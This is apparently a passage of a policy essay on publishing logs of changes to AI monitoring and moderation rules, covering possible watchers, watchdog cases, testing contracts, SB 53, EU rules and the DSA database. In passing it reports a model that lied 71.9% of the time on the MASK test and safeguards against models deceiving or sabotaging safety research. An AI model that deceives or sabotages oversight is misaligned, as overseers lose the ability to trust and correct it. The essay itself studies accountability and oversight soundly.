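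That 30-day rule is also an example of customers persuading a developer to change course. Anthropic had announced the rule, and large customers objected that it made the company's best models difficult to use with sensitive information. On September 2, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement for enterprise customers. These customers could object because they knew about the rule, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to listen. A log would give ordinary users the same information, but they would have less bargaining power than large customers.

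## Who would watch the log, and what they could do

Anthropic's large customers won a change to a retention rule because they knew about it and the company wanted their business. Most people who might read a public log would lack either the knowledge to judge its entries or the power to act on them.

Software could do part of the work, such as verifying proofs and sending alerts when retention periods get longer. To judge whether the company had a good reason to lower a threshold, a person would need test results, knowledge of the subject and perhaps access to a secret classifier.

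One person working full time could read the log of a company that made ten changes a day, which would come to 3,650 entries a year at half an hour each. If software set aside nine in ten entries as trivial, the rest would take less than five weeks. It would be harder to find a reader with the right expertise and access, and someone to pay for the work.

| Watcher | What it can see besides the log | Changes it could recognize | Who would pay | What it could do next |
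|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Their contracts and settings | Longer retention, new recipients | The customers | Renegotiate, sue or leave |
| Users | Their own chats and notices | Rules that affected them visibly | Nobody | Appeal, complain or leave |
| Journalists and campaign groups | Leaks and public documents | Political categories, broken promises | Readers and donors | Publicize it or complain to a regulator |
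| Academic testers | The service's answers | New refusals | Universities and grants | Publish the results |
| Paid auditors | Secret classifiers and records | Differences between the log and practice | Usually the AI company | Report a failure |
| Witnesses | Checkpoints and proofs | None | Donors, or the witnesses themselves | Refuse to cosign |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Breaches of a legal duty | Taxpayers | Investigate, fine or issue orders |
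| Rival developers | Their own similar systems | Technical changes | The rivals | Publicize it or court the customers |

### Customers and users

Business customers can already buy alerts about their suppliers. ConductAtlas' *AI & SaaS intelligence* warns companies about changes to prices, usage limits and the outside firms that handle their data. In October 2026, it reported that the coding tool Cursor had changed its privacy policy to let it collect more payment information. ConductAtlas has an interest in making such changes sound important, but its choice of topics shows what it expects businesses to pay for. A customer would probably be more willing to pay for an alert about its own data than for one about surveillance of other people.

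Few users would read a log. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) says research shows that most people never read the pop-ups and emails that announce new privacy policies.

Users can still recognize a harmful rule if they have evidence of how it affected them. Hicks gives the example of British school exams, which the authorities canceled in 2020 because of the pandemic. An algorithm awarded grades that matched each school's past results, so the overall figures looked normal. But students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and the authorities quickly switched to the predictions.

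When an AI company flags a user, it could give them similar evidence by naming the logged rule that triggered the flag, unless the flag is meant to be kept secret from them.

### The Midas Project and other policy trackers

The Midas Project, a watchdog and campaigning nonprofit, is the closest existing example of voluntary log watching. Its AI Policy Watchtower records edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The group also compares the policies with what the companies do and asks them to explain any differences. Gallagher describes several cases on the group's behalf in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

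The clearest case involved a numerical threshold. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The exact threshold made the apparent breach easy to spot, but the parties still disagreed about which models the rule covered, so a log entry needs to state this.

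In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new risk evaluations after any material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google said the evaluations of the earlier model applied, then added that it had done further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on this new model. The timing is consistent with her inference, but she doesn't report that Google confirmed it.

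The Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI shows how little a watcher can do if a company rejects its reading of a rule. OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, and the Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

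California's attorney general enforces the law that makes such frameworks binding, but his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Anyone could read the disputed text in this case, but the Midas Project would have had much less evidence if the dispute had been about a secret classifier.

The group's cases don't show how often companies break their own rules, since a campaign group naturally reports the worst examples. *Silent Revision* notes that Watchtower documents unannounced edits but doesn't define a measure of them or report how reliable its judgments are.

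Other trackers collect documents automatically. Open Terms Archive has a collection of 56 documents from 12 generative AI services and has checked them twice a day since November 11, 2025. A company could escape notice by reversing a change within a few hours. Harvard's Transparency Hub holds more than 20,000 policy documents from over 300 companies and lets readers compare versions. Donors fund the laboratory that runs it, so companies don't pay for their own scrutiny, but the work could stop if the donations ended.

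These projects could follow a public log with only small changes to their software. They would be good at preserving the text of each entry and showing what had changed, but someone would still have to decide which changes mattered.

### Academic testers and the contracts that limit them

Researchers can look for undocumented changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests chatbots on more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to discuss. The team tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek (in English and Chinese), and reports that the system can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones.

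The team also tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a tool that checks text for harmful content. This comes unusually close to testing an AI monitor directly, because the tool returns a classifier's verdict rather than a chatbot's reply. But OpenAI may use different classifiers or thresholds on ChatGPT, so a change in the endpoint doesn't establish that ChatGPT's monitoring changed.

If the company kept a log, researchers could compare it with their own test results. If they found a new refusal with no matching entry, they could ask the company about that refusal. They could also use matching entries to choose further tests, such as whether a new rule against "extremism" also caught ordinary religious speech.

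The companies' contracts may prevent some of this work. Of the six developers whose terms Abraham and Bucknall counted as restrictive, only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to build competing products, in language that might also cover tests. Cohere had the highest percentage score for transparency of the nine developers, so a company can publish a lot about its systems and still forbid outsiders to benchmark them.

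In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a competing-products clause, and press reports said benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way. But a researcher who depends on an account for a long study might avoid a test that could lead to losing access.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a fixed period. It would be better to require notice after the test, because a company that knew in advance could give the tester's account special treatment. The ban on commercial purposes would exclude some of the best-equipped testers, including rivals and perhaps paid auditors.

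### Rivals and paid auditors

Rival developers have the expertise that most watchers lack. An engineer who builds weapons classifiers at one company could probably tell whether another company's new false alarm rate was plausible. Rivals also have money and a motive to look for faults.

Competing developers are unreliable critics because they gain from exaggerating each other's faults. They might also use the log to copy a competitor's methods. And they have a reason to stay silent about some changes. If a government had asked every developer for the same political filter, a company that exposed a rival's filter would draw attention to its own.

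Paid auditors can sign confidentiality agreements and inspect classifiers, settings and stored records that nobody else outside the company may see, so they are best placed to find a rule that differs from its log entry. But if the company hires them, they may worry about losing the contract, and the company may limit what they can publish.

An auditor also needs a worthwhile standard to check against. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its Frontier Compliance Framework because it wrote the document to be easy to satisfy. Similarly, if an auditor of an AI monitor checked only that the company had followed its log, a company that accurately logged a political filter would pass.

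Gallagher points to financial auditing as an alternative. In the United States, the independent Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees it, so companies don't choose the standards that auditors apply to them. An equivalent body for AI monitors could limit what they flag and how long companies keep the results. Agreeing on these limits would be hard, but they would give auditors grounds to object to a rule as well as to an inaccurate record of it.

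### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must send each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

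| Measure | What the company must record or disclose | Who can see it | Whether it reaches monitoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Changes to its safety framework | The public | Only rules that the framework describes |
| EU Code of Practice | Changes to its safety framework | The AI Office | Only rules that the framework describes |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events while a high-risk system runs | The company, and authorities on request | May record a rule's effects, but isn't a public record of changes |

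SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. If a company's framework promises to run a classifier on questions about biological weapons, removing the classifier might count as a material change. Lowering its threshold probably wouldn't, unless the framework specified the threshold. Doubling the retention period for ordinary chats, or adding a category for political speech, would normally fall outside the framework.

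Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also covers protection of model weights and responses to safety incidents. Anthropic's summary of the framework doesn't mention retention of ordinary chats or referrals to the police. Anthropic also wrote that the law would ensure companies couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly". This seems too optimistic, because a company can publish a general justification without listing each commitment it weakened. *Silent Revision* proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which they could do in a log entry.

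Companies can also move a subject out of the framework. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI removed the risk of manipulation from its framework. It said it would instead address manipulation through its terms of service, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people used its models (Fortune, 2025). If a company did this today, its duty to publish changes to the framework wouldn't cover later changes to the monitoring.

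The AI Act's logging rules serve a different purpose: once they take effect, high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to record events automatically while they run. Investigators could use these records to work out why a system rejected an applicant. But the companies that provide or use the system keep the records, and most general chatbot conversations would fall outside the high-risk categories.

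Therefore, none of these measures requires a public record of changes to ordinary monitoring rules. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to Gallagher, the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

A regulator with enough power over AI companies could go further by demanding a log and checking it against their servers. Hicks describes a British regulator with similar powers, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which audits how the police obtain communications data. It inspects a limited number of offices in person, but can require telephone and internet companies to help, which could include building technical systems.

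### A public database of moderation decisions

The EU already requires a much larger public disclosure from social media companies. Under Article 24(5) of its Digital Services Act, online platforms must submit each content moderation decision, such as removing a post or suspending an account, to a public database "without undue delay", along with the reasons for it, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains. The database opened in September 2023, and researchers have since tested whether it is accurate and useful.

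*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyzed all 353 million entries that eight large platforms submitted in the first 100 days. It found many inconsistencies within the data and between the data and the platforms' own reports, most of all for X. For example, X reported using some automation in its moderation but listed no automated decisions in the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found the same problem with Facebook and Instagram, which reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database.

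Researchers could find these contradictions without access to the platforms' systems because the platforms had described the same activity in two places. They could check an AI company's log against its published annual totals in a similar way, but only if the company used comparable categories in both.

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined the same eight platforms between March and October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. They report 1.58 billion entries in total, but their figures for the individual platforms add up to 1.33 billion. Even the lower total is more than five million entries a day.

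Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change in moderation around the elections, although TikTok had told the EU it had created new automated measures for them. Those measures may have made little difference, or their effect may not have been visible in the database. TikTok suspended an unusually large number of accounts on May 10, but its database entries were too general for Tessa and colleagues to tell whether the suspensions were related to the elections. They also found that early concerns about the platforms' transparency remained a year after the database opened.

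A log of rule changes would avoid part of this problem. If TikTok had logged the new measures, readers could have seen when it introduced them without searching a billion decisions for their effects. But the company would still write the entries, and it could make them too vague to be useful. The EU's experience suggests that a legal duty can make companies submit enormous amounts of data without making the data reliable.

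### Deterrence and false assurance

Publishing the log is worthwhile even if few people read it. An employee who adds a political category to a monitor has to write an entry that includes a manager's job title. Both the employee and the manager know that a reporter, a judge or a former colleague may read it years later. Some employees will refuse, or ask for the order in writing. An entry that nobody reads at first can still become evidence, as happened with the unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, which sat in public logs for 18 months.

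Publication may matter most where official oversight is weak. Hicks cites research finding that published data can help people get around corrupt official audits in countries without effective accountability. If a regulator has been told to ignore a political filter, a foreign newspaper can still read about it in the log.

People may trust a system more because it has a public log, even if nobody competent reads the entries. A hospital, for example, might then skip its own checks. Hicks warns that the operator of a flawed system may design its disclosures to omit the flaws, and that large releases of data can obscure the important parts. Staff who fear blame may also keep fewer records, for example by settling a sensitive rule in conversation and logging only a bland summary.

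Which effect is stronger would depend largely on whether anyone had the job of reading the log and could make the company respond. Hicks doubts that informing regulators achieves much, because companies treat fines as a business cost, and thinks informing users may be more effective. For AI monitors, this relies too much on users, who can't inspect a secret classifier and may have no good alternative to the service. A regulator that could order a company to suspend a rule would have more influence than one that could only fine it.

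An AI company could reduce the risk of false assurance by publishing who reads its log, who pays them, how many entries they have reviewed and how it answered their questions. An independent auditor could also test the readers by working with the company to log a few fake rules, along with commitments that would later reveal them as tests. If a month passed and nobody had asked about a fake rule to flag trade union organizers, the company couldn't honestly claim that the public was watching. The auditor would have to do this rarely, because fake entries could cause alarm and make readers doubt the real ones.

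### When a government openly orders a wider rule

Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring chatbots to flag insults to the army and report the users to the police. There is no gag order, so the company logs the new category, the recipient and the legal basis before the rule takes effect. The witnesses cosign the checkpoint, and attestation confirms that the servers are running the logged classifier. The company then starts sending users' names to the police, even though every safeguard has worked.

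Hicks points out that even a perfectly built system can cause harm if it applies harmful rules as intended. The log can't stop the company from obeying the law. The regulator that would normally punish misuse may be responsible for enforcing the new rule, and local journalists may risk arrest for criticizing it.

The entry could even help the government, because people who learn that a chatbot reports insults to the army may stop discussing the army at all, including in ways the law still allows. But it would be worse to let them type something without knowing that it could lead to a visit from the police.

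People outside the government's control could do more with the information. Foreign customers could check the scope field to see whether the rule applied to their conversations. Shareholders and employees could press the company to challenge the law or withdraw the service from that country, much as Apple withdrew a feature from Britain. Lawyers could use the entry as evidence in a constitutional court, or in an international court if the country accepted that court's authority.

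The log could also reveal that a company had gone further than the law required. A nervous legal department might tell engineers to flag complaints about the defense budget, even though the law mentioned only insults. Anyone could compare the published definition with the statute and ask the company to narrow it. If the government later widened the law itself, the dated entries would show each step, but the company would still have to apply the new version or leave the country.
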